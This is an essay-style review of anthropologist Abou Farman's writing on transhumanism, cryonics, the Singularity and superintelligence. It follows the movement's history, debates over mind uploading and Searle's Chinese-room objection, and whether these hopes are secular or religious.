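# Abou Farman on superintelligence, immortality and the end of the human

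## Farman's fieldwork and the movement's path into Silicon Valley

Abou Farman is an anthropologist at the New School for Social Research in New York. Farman's best-known work is about Americans who hope to escape death through technology, many of whom also expect machines to become far more intelligent than people. It began as a doctoral dissertation at the City University of New York, *Secular immortal* (Farman Farmaian, 2012), which carries the author's full surname. The dissertation is about three groups: people who freeze the dead in the hope of reviving them (cryonics), biologists of ageing who want to extend life radically (biogerontology), and people who look to artificial intelligence. Its catalogue record lists Talal Asad, an anthropologist known for work on secularism, as a contributor. The New School's staff profile, *Abou Farman*, lists Farman as an Associate Professor now working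 on projects of indigenous autonomy in the Peruvian Amazon.

Farman's main texts appeared between 2010 and 2022. The first, *The Intelligent Universe* (2010), is a report for the magazine Maisonneuve, based partly on a conference of AI enthusiasts in New York. Journal articles followed the dissertation, among them "Re-enchantment Cosmologies" (2012), "Speculative Matter" (2013) and "Mind Out of Place" (2019), as did some short essays for The Immanent Frame, a blog about secularism and religion. The book, *On Not Dying*, was published in 2020. *Transhumanism* (2022), an encyclopedia entry, gives the most compact version of the history and the political complaint.

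Secularism usually means the separation of church and state. Asad argued that certain background assumptions have to be in place before anyone can draw that line, and Farman calls these assumptions "the secular". Under these assumptions, questions are either scientific or religious, and death is final. e-flux's *Towards a Post-Secular Aesthetics* gives the example that even people who believe in an afterlife do not plan on acting in this world after they die.

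In the dissertation, immortalism is an active commitment to using technology to overcome whatever ends a person's biological life. Transhumanism is the wider movement to overcome human physical and mental limits through technology. A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds human thinking in nearly every field. Some transhumanists expect such minds to bring about the Singularity, when machines cleverer than their designers build still cleverer machines, and so on, until change comes too fast for humans to foresee. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the idea in a 1993 lecture at a NASA-sponsored symposium, where he predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended." People who expect the Singularity and want to prepare for it or bring it about call themselves Singularitarians.

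### From frozen bodies to Google

Farman's entry starts the movement's history with Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher who began thinking about death while in hospital with a wound from the Second World War. Ettinger published a science fiction story about freezing and immortality in 1948, then argued for the idea in a non-fiction book, *The Prospect of Immortality*. Doubleday accepted the book after Isaac Asimov approved it. It was translated into eleven languages and got Ettinger onto Johnny Carson's television show, but almost nobody volunteered to be frozen.

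Early cryonics practice was worse than Farman's short account suggests. A book review in Undark (2022) mentions a botched attempt in 1965 and more than a dozen others after it. It also mentions one lost body, others that decomposed in shared storage, and a police raid in search of a hidden head.

Farman begins with cryonics because it became a "catchment site" for people with other unusual projects: space enthusiasts, cryobiologists, science fiction writers and, most important for what followed, computer scientists. He argues that it attracted them because it involved actual bodies and an actual practice. Ettinger was already suggesting that a self might continue on something other than a biological brain, and his *Man into Superman* (1972) describes personalities stored in electronic data banks.

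The next figure is Fereidoun Esfandiary, an Iranian-born writer who took the name FM-2030. Disillusioned with Cold War politics, nationalism and the language of human rights, he turned, in Farman's phrase, "from earthly to cosmic politics". He taught at the New School and then at UCLA, where West Coast futurists gathered around him. He has been in cold storage at Alcor, the main American cryonics company, since July 2000.

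In California, the philosopher Max More and a collaborator who went by Tom Morrow founded a journal and an institute called Extropy, a name chosen as the opposite of entropy, the physical tendency towards disorder. Many of its members came from L-5, a group that promoted space colonies. According to *Cryonics in the Cradle of Technocivilization*, a 2016 essay on the blog of CASTAC (a committee of anthropologists who study science and computing), the separate projects came together in L-5. Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky brought mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a mind to a computer. Eric Drexler brought nanotechnology, building things atom by atom, and the cryonicist Saul Kent brought suspended animation.

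Farman gives two different accounts of how the World Transhumanist Association formed in 1998. In 2010 Farman wrote that it "broke off" from the Extropy Institute, but in the 2022 entry Farman wrote that the institute's dissolution led to the association's formation. Farman names the philosophers David Pearce and Nick Bostrom as its co-founders, and in 2010 put its membership at six thousand.

The AI branch got its own organisation in 2000, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Farman twice names the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the programmer Tyler Emerson as its founders. In its first years the institute was little more than an email list. Yudkowsky feared that a superintelligence might destroy people by accident, and wanted research on how to make one safe. This put him at odds with Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who had popularised the subject with rising curves of technological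 progress. In the Maisonneuve report, Yudkowsky asks Kurzweil at a public event whether the Singularity is good or bad and what anyone can do about it, and Kurzweil has no answer.

Kurzweil joined the institute anyway, first as an adviser and then as a board member. Farman sees this as a practical bargain, since Kurzweil needed a link to the activists and they needed his reputation and contacts. One of those contacts was Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, whose money helped make the institute financially secure. The institute's annual Singularity Summit drew more than nine hundred people in 2009.

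Google was the last to get involved, hiring Kurzweil and then starting the California Life Company, or Calico, to work on ageing. INSEAD's *From Inequality to Immortality* confirms this outline, dating Calico to 2013 with a billion dollars in funding. The 2016 CASTAC essay notes that one of the established biologists Calico hired, Cynthia Kenyon, had attended early L-5 meetings. The essay also has the best explanation of how cryonics gained respectability in these years, which is that it became associated with more respected people and companies, although there had been no breakthrough in freezing or reviving people. Researchers had restored function to rabbit kidneys cooled to −45 degrees, which is far short of reviving a brain, and the professional society for cryobiologists still barred anyone who froze the dead for reanimation. But friends who used to scoff now told the essay's author,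 "if Google has taken it on you know something's going to happen".

Thiel still has this ambition. Torres (2025), in a hostile article, *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, quotes a *New York Times* interview in which Thiel hesitated at length before saying that the human race should survive. He then called for people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

### Molecules in place of institutions

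Farman's political objection, stated in the dissertation's abstract, is that immortalists look to a future in which people solve human problems "not through socio-political rearrangements but the rearrangement of matter". The encyclopedia entry contrasts this with the Enlightenment, which transhumanists claim as their heritage. They like to cite the Marquis de Condorcet, whose sketch of human progress (1792) ends with an epoch in which growing knowledge abolishes inequality. Condorcet thought science would drive progress by rearranging society, whereas transhumanists propose to rearrange molecules and atoms, or to turn the world into information. Farman thinks this suits a politics that pushes state and society aside and leaves individuals responsible for their own health and advancement.

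Farman's own historical work shows that this contrast is too neat. In *Social Science, Socialist Scientists, and the Future of Utopias*, a 2015 essay for the CASTAC blog, he goes back to J. D. Bernal and J. B. S. Haldane, British scientists of the 1920s whom transhumanists also claim as ancestors. Bernal was a communist who imagined space colonies and bionic implants, and worried that humanity might split into an enhanced species and an ordinary one. Haldane, a socialist, warned that science tends to "magnify injustices". Neither had to choose between changing matter and changing society. The essay does establish that transhumanists kept these men's predictions and mostly left out their socialism, which is a narrower criticism but, I think, harder to answer.

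The movement's omissions extend beyond socialism. Farman describes it as overwhelmingly white and mostly Anglo-American, and says it hardly ever treats racism, colonialism or class as important to humanity's future. It also says little about its debts to the military. Kurzweil advised DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and Thiel's company Palantir works in policing and surveillance. Farman notes that Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* presents the Department of Defense as an enlightened laboratory and never as an organisation that kills people.

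Military funding alone proves little, since DARPA also paid for the early internet, as Farman acknowledges. The objection is stronger against Kurzweil's curve, which runs from flint tools to microchips and makes progress look as if it happens without anyone funding or directing it. The Summit organiser Michael Anissimov wrote of joining the Singularity "revolution" that "there probably is no choice", because superintelligence would affect everyone, like it or not. If he is right, the people building it are making a deeply political decision for everyone else.

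Forecasts also give status to the people who make them. In 2010 Farman argued that Dolly the sheep, the genome project and a computer's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess had unsettled ordinary ideas of what is natural and what is human in the 1990s. Nobody could confidently say what would come next, and groups with a detailed story about the future moved from the margins into serious debate. "Prediction is the new basis of authority," Farman wrote. This explains why people listened to the futurists, but not whether the futurists were right. Forecasts with dates can be checked. Maisonneuve's *Intelligent Reactions to 'The Intelligent Universe'* includes a response from the blog Naked Capitalism that mocked decades of promised miracles and asked when they would start. That criticism has held up much less well than the political complaint.

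Giulio Prisco took the political complaint as an insult. An Italian transhumanist trained in theoretical physics, he had flown to the 2009 Summit to show support, despite having written a blog post titled "I am a Singularitarian who does not believe in the Singularity". He told Farman that critics were free to call the Singularity impossible or undesirable, but that he would not accept being taken for a naive science fiction geek after an upbringing in Italian Marxism. "Technology is political," he said. His protest is a fair warning against inferring from Kurzweil's book that every Singularitarian is ignorant of power, but Kurzweil's curve still leaves politics out.

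Jamais Cascio, a forecaster at the Institute for the Future, was speaking at a rival event seventy blocks downtown. He had addressed the 2007 Summit, took the alertness drug modafinil, and expected intelligent machines soon, so his criticism did not rest on doubt about the technology. He argued that people write the code and will continue to shape what intelligent systems do, and that humans and machines may merge gradually, through devices such as cochlear implants, without a great rupture. He said that "software is political," and so artificial general intelligence "will also have politics". Cascio added that many Singularity proponents dislike the body and the mess of human relations, but this was his impression of the people he had met and is a weaker point than the one about code.

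James Hughes, a sociologist and former president of the World Transhumanist Association, advocates a transhumanism that includes democratic politics. Farman reports that Hughes favours a regulated civil libertarianism and has tried to distinguish socially progressive transhumanists from Silicon Valley's billionaires. Hughes is a counterexample to any claim that the technology must come with free-market politics. The Russian transhumanists that the anthropologist Anya Bernstein studied are another, since they are often openly collectivist. Farman acknowledges this variety but replies that the free-market wing has the money and the influence. The history from Thiel to Google supports that narrower claim about which wing dominates.

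### The argument of *On Not Dying*

The book's six chapters cover ideas of immortality, the movement's history, the suspension of life, the status of frozen persons, the cosmos, and finally progress and despair. Public Books' *Can Anthropology Look to the Future?* gives the fullest account of the reasoning. Secular people live with two kinds of time that do not fit together: a short life that medicine brings to a close, and a scientific universe billions of years old with no purpose in it. Death is hard to define medically, so law and the state help decide when a person has ended. Immortalists exploit that uncertainty. They argue that if a mind is fundamentally information, then a frozen brain that still holds the information belongs to a "deanimated" person rather than a corpse, and a computer might one day run the same person. The argument then widens to a universe whose destiny is intelligence.

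The last part returns to politics. Langford (2021), in *Review of On Not Dying*, summarises it as claiming that immortalism is the newest frontier of a colonialism rooted in white supremacy, and that computer-minded technologists have narrowed the future to what algorithms can express. The Public Books reviewer gives a milder version, that Farman's subjects often take "American" to mean "human".

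Langford also describes the book as more an analysis of secular ideas about death than an ethnography of cryonics, with the immortalists mostly representing intellectual positions. The book can therefore show what those positions assume and where they conflict, but it is a poor guide to how many immortalists hold each one or how they live with it. In *Response to Langford's review of On Not Dying*, Farman remarks that Langford engages with the broader ideas but not with the book's legal issues or histories, which contain much of its documentary material.

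Anthropologists still draw on the book. In *The Ends of Life*, Zigon (2026) looked to the immortalists for a kind of hope that could carry people through a catastrophe, and was disappointed. Farman had described a "hope ethos" that values a posthuman form of life, measured by power, accuracy and speed, above humanness. Zigon concludes that this is closer to nihilism than to hope, because nobody can build a human life around such measures. Yet some of the immortalists' hopes are recognisably human, whether or not machines can fulfil them. Ettinger hoped that transhumanity would bring greater warmth between people, and Kurzweil promises more beauty, creativity and love.

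## Superintelligence as saviour and successor

The love Kurzweil promises is part of a theory of the whole universe. In a passage Farman quotes, Kurzweil writes that once people have created real AI, intelligence, beauty and the ability to love will spread through the matter and energy around us, and then outward until no "dumb" matter is left. Farman calls this theory informatic cosmology. He uses "cosmology" as anthropologists do, for an account of both what the universe contains and how people relate to it, and he argues in an essay for The Immanent Frame that such an account need not be religious.

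Farman's encyclopedia entry sets out three premises. The first is that all matter consists of information, or can at least be represented as information, so brains and computers lie on one continuum. The second is that the universe develops from simple to complex forms of information, with humans as one stage on the way to superintelligence. The third is that information can move from one material to another, so a mind could leave the brain and run on a computer.

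The words "or at least" matter a lot, because if information only describes a brain, even a perfect description might not be a mind. Similarly, a computer model can capture a storm well enough to predict the rain, but it doesn't produce any rain. Minds can move to computers only if the pattern is all there is to a mind. Burdett and Leung (2023) make a related objection, that the transhumanist idea of information accounts poorly for the integrity of the physical world. But their alternative also separates the natural from the supernatural, which few transhumanists would accept.

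The information premise has respectable scientific origins. After the Second World War, researchers in cybernetics treated both animals and machines as systems that adjust their behaviour to incoming signals, as a thermostat does. Claude Shannon defined information for engineers, and within a decade other scientists were applying his definition to biology, psychology and physics. Farman quotes the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, who held that all physical things are "information-theoretic in origin", and the MIT engineer Seth Lloyd, who describes cosmic history as a huge quantum computation. Transhumanists did not invent the idea, but neither remark is about moving a person into a computer.

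Farman also explains that the theory appeals to people because order and complexity increase in the informatic universe, whereas physicists had expected the universe to run down until nothing more could happen. Order can grow in one place while disorder grows overall, so the theory breaks no physical law, but that is no reason to expect order to keep growing for ever.

### Six epochs and a waking universe

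Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, divides the growth into six epochs.

| Epoch | Where the information is |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atomic structures |
| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Neural patterns |
| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Technology that has absorbed the methods of biology |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy everywhere |

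Each epoch supplies the means of making the next, a process Kurzweil calls indirection. Chemistry produced DNA, which recorded what had worked. Evolution guided by DNA produced brains, and brains capable of abstract thought, with thumbs to act on it, produced technology. The Singularity begins in the fifth epoch and spreads from Earth in the sixth. In an interview for Big Think, Kurzweil placed the present late in the fourth epoch. According to *At the Cusp of a New Epoch* (Blog of the APA, 2024), his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* places it in the fifth, with brain–computer interfaces merging human intelligence with technology.

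To show that the whole process accelerates, Kurzweil plots milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web by how long ago each one happened and how long the next one took to arrive. On logarithmic scales the points fall roughly on a straight line, and he says this does not depend on his choice of milestones, because fifteen other lists show the same trend. But on any list, the gap between a milestone and the next one cannot be longer than the time from that milestone to today, so the gaps have to shrink as the list nears the present. The growth of computing power is better evidence, but only of acceleration in computers.

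In his 2002 talk *The Intelligent Universe*, whose title Farman later used for the Maisonneuve report, Kurzweil assumed that computing capacity grows a thousandfold every decade. Over thirty decades, it would grow by a factor of (10³)³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, which matches Lloyd's estimate of the number of bits in the universe. Intelligence could then fill the universe within three centuries, provided that the growth never slows and that someone finds a way round the speed of light. Kurzweil acknowledged that the second condition was a conjecture. Without it, three hundred years of travel would cover only a small part of one galaxy.

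He also finds a purpose in all this, which is to move towards greater intelligence and knowledge. He notes that the laws of physics exactly suit the growth of complexity. Yet he also mentions a well-known explanation for this, the anthropic principle, which says that anyone able to ask about the laws must live in a universe where the laws are suitable. If that explanation is right, the fit can be explained without a purpose.

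The idea that the universe is waking up is much older than Kurzweil's book. Julian Huxley's 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, to which Farman traces the movement's name, opens with the claim that the universe "is becoming conscious of itself" in a few human beings. Huxley, an evolutionary biologist with eugenicist views, compared humanity to someone suddenly made managing director of evolution, who never applied for the job and can't refuse it. Farman notes that this puts humans in an odd position, since they direct evolution but are only the vehicle for a destiny beyond them. He argues that later transhumanists followed this logic to its conclusion and assigned that destiny to machines.

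Huxley defined transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", and considered a well-integrated personality the highest product of evolution. He wanted better education, beautiful towns and techniques of spiritual development. His essay doesn't mention thinking machines. Kurzweil's last epoch resembles Huxley's opening sentence, but Huxley gave no reason why people would disappear.

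### Being saved and being replaced

Farman's texts contain two hopes about AI that are easy to confuse. The first is that AI will be a saviour that lets the individual go on living. The second is that AI will be a successor better than humanity, and that this will be good whether or not anyone survives.

Salvation by uploading requires the transfer premise, because the person has to survive the move. Kurzweil gave the reasoning in his 2002 talk, where he called death a tragedy because all the information in a person is lost. Succession requires the growth premise and the judgement that greater intelligence is worth more. In the Maisonneuve report, Farman describes the consolation this offers, which is that if no human survives, the universe will at least be full of something valuable in itself.

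AI could also save lives without uploading, by keeping people alive in their own bodies. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil telling an audience in 2024 that by 2029 diligent people would get back a year of life for every year that passed, and later more than a year. His fallback plan does depend on the transfer premise. In case he dies too early, he plans to leave instructions for post-Singularity robots to sort through his belongings, which could help him only if robots can put a person together again from what he left behind.

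Kurzweil avoids choosing between the hopes by predicting a merger. According to the book's summary on his site, Writings by Ray Kurzweil, the world "will still be human". But he guessed in 2002 that perhaps one part in a trillion of future intelligence would be biological, and he left open whether that intelligence would consist of many people, one being or everybody merged. For anyone who wants to go on living, that question matters most. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* suggests a similar difficulty by placing AI among the "major evolutionary transitions", the biologists' term for changes in which smaller entities combine into larger ones. If AI is a change of that kind, people might last as cells last in a body, which is not what immortalists hope for.

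Suppose a clinic scans the brain of a seventy-year-old woman with a failing heart and reproduces its pattern in a computer, which then answers questions as she would. The philosopher John Searle, who reviewed an earlier book by Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books in 1999, asked what happens if the old body is still alive. Which one is she? If the clinic makes a million copies, which of them owns her house? Langford raises the same difficulty as a question of motive. If the revived mind is someone else, why should the dying woman want to create it, and how would it satisfy her curiosity about the future?

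Suppose all that goes well and the mind in the computer really is hers, so the hope of salvation has come true. Over the next fifty years, machines design better machines, with nothing copied from human brains and no human purposes, until they are as far beyond her as she is beyond an ant. She is safe if they keep her running, but if they want her computer for something else, she dies after all and the hope of salvation has failed. On the successor view, the outcome is a success either way, and would have been just as good if she had died at seventy. Langford remarks that immortalists' faith in progress seems to keep them from imagining that they could be irrelevant to the future that might revive them. The woman could try to keep up by rebuilding her own mind, but after enough rebuilding it is again unclear which mind is hers.

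At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Farman talked to Ben Goertzel, a researcher at the Singularity Institute who did not mind the prospect of human irrelevance. Goertzel expected humans to become obsolete without necessarily dying out. He pointed out that ants and pigs go on doing what they do although they are not the most complex or interesting creatures on the planet, and he hoped that some humans would continue in their current form too. But if it came down to it, he said, he would not hesitate to annihilate himself "in favour of some amazing superbeing." One of the readers whose comments Maisonneuve printed took the opposite view and refused to betray the species for a "post-human geek fantasy".

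Goertzel was offering only his own life, and he cared what happened to other people. His talk at the Summit was about "beneficial" AI (The New Atlantis, 2009). In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) looked for ways to make advanced AI friendlier to humans, although they doubted that anyone could guarantee it. Still, his remark is the plainest statement in the Maisonneuve report of the judgement on which succession depends. He had given his reason in Forbes, writing that future minds "will experience growth and joy beyond human capability." So he values these minds' feelings as well as their intelligence, and his sacrifice makes sense only if they feel something.

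Other people make the prediction without the judgement. In 2014 Elon Musk hoped that humanity was not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, the small program that starts the main one. Arena's *The Silicon Man* sets this beside Musk's update of April 2025, in which he still thought this likely but no longer expressed the hope. Dorobantu (2021), in *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*, discusses futurists who do make the judgement, including Kurzweil and James Lovelock. He calls their view that humanity fulfils its cosmic destiny by inventing AI the "midwife proposal". Bostrom goes some way in the same direction, as Farman notes, by counting a permanent failure to become posthuman as an existential risk.

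### Whether anyone is there

Farman reports that the literary scholar Katherine Hayles objects to the whole idea of moving a mind. She argues that transhumanists call themselves materialists but repeat Descartes's dualism by treating the mind as separable from its matter. In her view, a state of silicon cannot be the same as a state of neurons and synapses, so the attempt to reproduce consciousness will fail.

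The charge of dualism seems too quick. A tune needs some instrument but no particular violin, and someone can think the same of minds without believing in souls. But defenders of uploading still need evidence that the details a scan leaves out do not matter to the person. The philosopher David Roden replies, again in Farman's account, that even if human minds cannot move, computers might develop powerful and unpredictable mental states of their own. If Hayles and Roden are both right, the woman of seventy dies in the clinic, though strange new minds may later develop in computers.

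Searle's doubt affects both hopes. His review appeared two years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, scored them on about 8,000 factors, and chose the move that led to the highest score. Searle argued that the machine's symbols had meaning, as chess or anything else, only for the people who used it. He imagined a man who cannot play chess locked in a room with a rule book. The man receives symbols, looks up what to do and passes other symbols back. With a good enough book, he wins without understanding chess. Searle concluded that no computer can understand chess just by running a program, and that a simulated brain is not conscious, just as a simulated stomach cannot digest a pizza.

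The New York Review of Books printed Kurzweil's reply a month later. He wrote that the man is only the processor and that the understanding belongs to the whole system: "I understand English, but none of my neurons do." He said he was proposing a "functionally equivalent re-creation" of the brain, not a simulation, and that a properly designed artificial stomach would digest the pizza. Searle asked what had to be equivalent, since a calculator gives the same answers as a person without having any of the person's thoughts. The stomach example supports Searle, because an artificial stomach would need chemistry and could not digest anything by computing. Kurzweil's point about the system is better, because even if the man does not understand chess, the man, the book and his notes together might. Searle answered that symbols alone never add up to meaning, which repeats the claim in dispute.

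Farman draws a stronger conclusion from Searle than Searle himself did, writing that if Searle is right "there would be no posthuman case to make". Searle claimed that more computing power is no evidence of consciousness, but he admitted that he could not prove a computer unconscious. He also saw no objection in principle to a conscious machine made with some chemistry other than neurons, so long as it shared the brain's power to cause consciousness. Conscious successors therefore remain possible on Searle's view, though faster chips alone would not be enough to produce them. The uncertainty is especially serious for the woman in the computer, because a machine that only imitated her would also tell her family she was fine.

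All of this is compatible with machines being clever. In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Such results answer doubts about whether machines could compete with the best human thinkers, but they don't answer Searle's argument, because he assumed for the sake of argument that everything Kurzweil said about computing power would come true. A correct proof also doesn't show that the machine that produced it is worth more than a mathematician.

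### Which minds count

Farman wants people to find more mind in nature, so relying on Searle would be awkward for him. Langford describes him as sympathetic to panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout matter, and in The Immanent Frame he finds a hidden version of it in informatic cosmology. Farman complains that transhumanists open the universe to other minds and then value only the kind that a computer can translate and reshape. He cites Andrew Pickering, who studies science and technology, on other powers of the brain that people might develop through meditation or psychedelic experiments. He also cites Susan Levin, who says that transhumanists tend to dismiss emotion as irrational, although neuroscientists have found that good decisions depend on it. Farman suspects a loop in which people learn from computers to behave like computers and then come to value that behaviour.

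Kurzweil can answer part of this, since he lists love and beauty among the things the machines will have. But he includes them because he thinks they, too, are patterns of information. If some part of human life turned out not to be computable, his sixth epoch would not include it.

Farman then compares this ranking of minds with colonialism. Colonisers divided people into "civilised" and "primitive", and he thinks transhumanists repeat the division when they separate the enhanced from "regular old Homo sapiens" and ignore the history that makes enhancement available to some people first. The comparison is weak in one respect, because colonisers were wrong about the people they ranked, who could reason as well as they could, whereas a superintelligence really would out-think everyone. But thinking better is not the same as mattering more, and both the colonisers and Goertzel, on his bench,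 moved from one to the other.

In The Immanent Frame, Farman turns to an alternative, the anthropologist Alfred Gell's interpretation of Polynesian cosmologies. In Gell's reading, a person emerges from an undivided universe and returns to it at death, "as if the living individual had never been at all." Tattoos protected the self during life, and after death someone had to peel the tattooed skin from the corpse so that the person could rejoin the whole. In this view, nobody survives as an individual and nothing superior takes over. Farman wonders whether it could provide an ethics for the present, but he does not work one out.

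Transhumanists reply to their critics that nobody can coherently accept hearing aids and reject neural implants, or welcome medicine that saves lives and reject the attempt to end death. Farman thinks this overlooks important differences by treating all medicine as early transhumanism. It is still a good argument for implants, because it is hard to say why a device should be acceptable outside the ear but not inside it.

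Kurzweil extended the argument to the whole brain, asking why a person's consciousness would not continue if surgeons replaced the brain piece by piece with such devices. Searle answered that an implant acts physically on the brain, so someone rebuilt this way would still be hardware, not the software Kurzweil had promised. Even if gradual replacement works, it preserves only people who already exist. No series of small steps leads from anyone now alive to the minds that machines build from scratch.

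## Why Farman calls these hopes secular

Farman thinks it is a mistake to read the Singularity movement as religious. He gave his reasons in *Informatic cosmologies and the anxieties of immanence*, an essay that The Immanent Frame published on October 25, 2017. The movement's hopes for life after death, a transformed world and minds far above our own do sound like religion, and people who make fun of the Singularity call it the rapture of the nerds. Immanence here means that there is no god outside the universe, so any purpose the universe has must lie within it.

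Farman's first premise is that science, since Immanuel Kant at the latest, has given up on asking what the universe means or what it is for. Astronomers describe what exists and how it came to be, but mostly don't ask what it might mean for people. His second premise is that secular people then treat any answer to the abandoned question as religious. An astronomer can tell an audience that the universe took billions of years to produce brains, and they will accept this as science. But if the astronomer adds that producing brains was the universe's purpose, they will think the claim is religious, even though the astronomer hasn't mentioned a god, scripture or soul.

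The last premise is that this sorting is, in Farman's words, "an effect of the secular." It comes from the way modern people assign facts to science and purposes to religion. When people classify Kurzweil's waking universe as religious, they are applying that division rather than identifying anything religious in the theory.

This reasoning seems right, but it answers only the argument from subject matter. Someone could still show that Kurzweil's theory came from Christianity, or that its believers hold it as a faith. This reasoning also doesn't show that the theory is scientific. Scientists had good reason to drop the question of purpose, because they could not test the answers. Kurzweil cannot test his answer either.

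Farman also points out in The Immanent Frame that the story is common among well-known scientists. He cites the physicist Marcelo Gleiser, who divides cosmic history into four ages, from the Big Bang to intelligent life, and Freeman Dyson, who wrote of "a universe growing without limit in richness and complexity." But a universe can grow richer without having a purpose, and purpose is the part of Kurzweil's theory that reminds people of religion.

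At a conference at Columbia University in 2011, Farman cited surveys in which atheists and agnostics made up between 72 and 85 per cent of the members of transhumanist and related groups. Pagans and followers of other religions were a minority. These figures are evidence that most members are not conventional believers. They are weak evidence against the critics discussed below, who say that atheists have built a substitute for the religion they lost, because those critics would also expect to find many atheists in these groups.

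The same conference paper described people who wanted the religious label. Terasem is an organisation in Florida that pursues immortality through AI and nanotechnology. It uses spiritual language, although its founder, Martine Rothblatt, rejects supernatural explanations. William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist of religion who worked at the US National Science Foundation, called for "really aggressive, attractive space religions" that would drive out the traditional ones. Giulio Prisco, the transhumanist who told Farman that technology is political, took up the idea and founded an Order of Cosmic Engineers to fill the universe with benign intelligence.

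In *Mind out of Place*, Farman (2019) explains such groups by arguing that secularism, which is supposed to contain religion, mark its boundaries and perhaps eventually replace it, "keeps generating religion and spirituality as its own effect." The 2017 argument suggests how this could happen. If a culture reserves questions of purpose for religion, an engineer who wants to discuss the purpose of the universe will find that the available words are mostly religious. Farman concludes that it is more useful to ask what new kinds of groups, selves and loyalties are forming than whether transhumanism is a religion.

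Farman, Eke and Scarlett (2024), in *Spiritual Cyborg*, followed this programme by comparing virtual reality, gaming and mind uploading in Europe, the United States and Japan. They found that users of the technology give spiritual meaning to the experience of leaving their bodies, while researchers take the same experience as a reason to say that souls and gods exist only in the brain. They call this an "ontological opportunity", a chance for people to remake their sense of what is real and what a body is. Labelling the technology only "religious" or only "secular" would leave out one of these two responses.

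### The case for a Christian inheritance

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) listed three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: believers feel alienated in the world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies so they can live in it. Geraci found all three in popular science books on robotics and AI. In these books, frustration with the limits of the body replaces alienation, and the promises come with the authority of science.

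Farman objects that this approach cannot account for the new technologies, philosophies and kinds of person that transhumanism produces. A frozen body with unsettled legal status is a good example, since the Book of Revelation does little to explain it. But the objection shows only that Geraci's account is incomplete, because a movement can inherit its hopes from Christianity and still do new things with them.

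Geraci's list also has a more specific weakness, which is that it fits the hope for a successor badly. It suits the hope that AI will save people, because the purified body belongs to someone who existed before, but Goertzel was willing to give up his place in the new world altogether. The historian Thomas Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, found better Christian precedents for the hope for a successor. Medieval mystics wrote of a divine intellect towards which all history tends and whose arrival wipes out everything human. In the twentieth century the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected civilisation to grow into a planetary brain, and thought its triumph would require "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind."

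Émile Torres, a philosopher and former transhumanist, makes the accusation more bluntly. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres groups transhumanism, effective altruism and five related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and calls them a "secular religion." In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres compares the Singularity to the Rapture, AI catastrophe to the last judgement, and cryonics to resurrection. The movement promises immortality and a paradise without suffering, and because it plans to settle space, that paradise would literally be in the heavens.

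The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about it. If working together for a better world makes a religion, Brennan is "all for religion." This is a fair answer to the vaguer part of the charge, since a definition that broad would also cover trade unions. But it doesn't address the resurrection of the dead, which is a more specific parallel with religion.

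Torres draws a more useful distinction in *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, published in Truthdig in April 2025. Eschatology is the study of last things. A descriptive eschatology says that digital beings will replace biological ones, and a normative one adds that they should. The descriptive claim is a forecast that people can hold on the evidence, like a forecast about the climate. The normative claim ranks the beings that come last above those that came before, and the comparison with religion is much more persuasive there. Torres nevertheless describes the whole outlook as quasi-religious.

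### Bialecki and van Geuns between the two sides

The anthropologist Jon Bialecki accepts Farman's historical claim that transhumanism could become a self-conscious movement only after religion had lost its monopoly on ultimate questions: "If the Church cannot speak authoritatively about eternity, perhaps some futurists can?" Together with Farman's 2017 essay, this explains fairly fully how the opportunity arose, since churches had lost the authority to answer questions about eternity and scientists had stopped trying to answer them.

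Bialecki cautions that the claim has to be weighed against the many transhumanist organisations with religious trappings, such as Terasem, the Turing Church and the Church of Perpetual Life. He is equally wary of the common counterargument that the quest for immortality can't be purely secular because it is as old as the epic of Gilgamesh. The modern idea could have ancient precursors and still be different from them.

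Bialecki's own fieldwork was among Mormon transhumanists. In Farman's summary, Bialecki says that Mormonism and transhumanism "rhyme" because both allow for the dead being raised, humans becoming gods, and people living in endlessly nested simulated worlds. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *From Atheism to Religious Transhumanism* (2024) recommends combining the two, arguing that secular transhumanists lack the rich aesthetic grounding that religion supplies. Mormon transhumanists combine them deliberately, so no one needs to show that their transhumanism has a hidden religious side. They also show that not every transhumanist is secular. "Secular" may still describe the conditions that made the movement possible, and Bialecki finds that part of Farman's claim convincing.

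In August 2026 the religion scholar Suzanne van Geuns took a related approach to the people who now run or invest in AI companies. In The Immanent Frame, she examined manifestos by the investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who all announce that humanity is entering a new age of intelligence. Andreessen's manifesto has the rhythm of a creed ("We believe in evolution"). Amodei writes that humanity was already heading for peace and prosperity, and that AI "gets us there more quickly."

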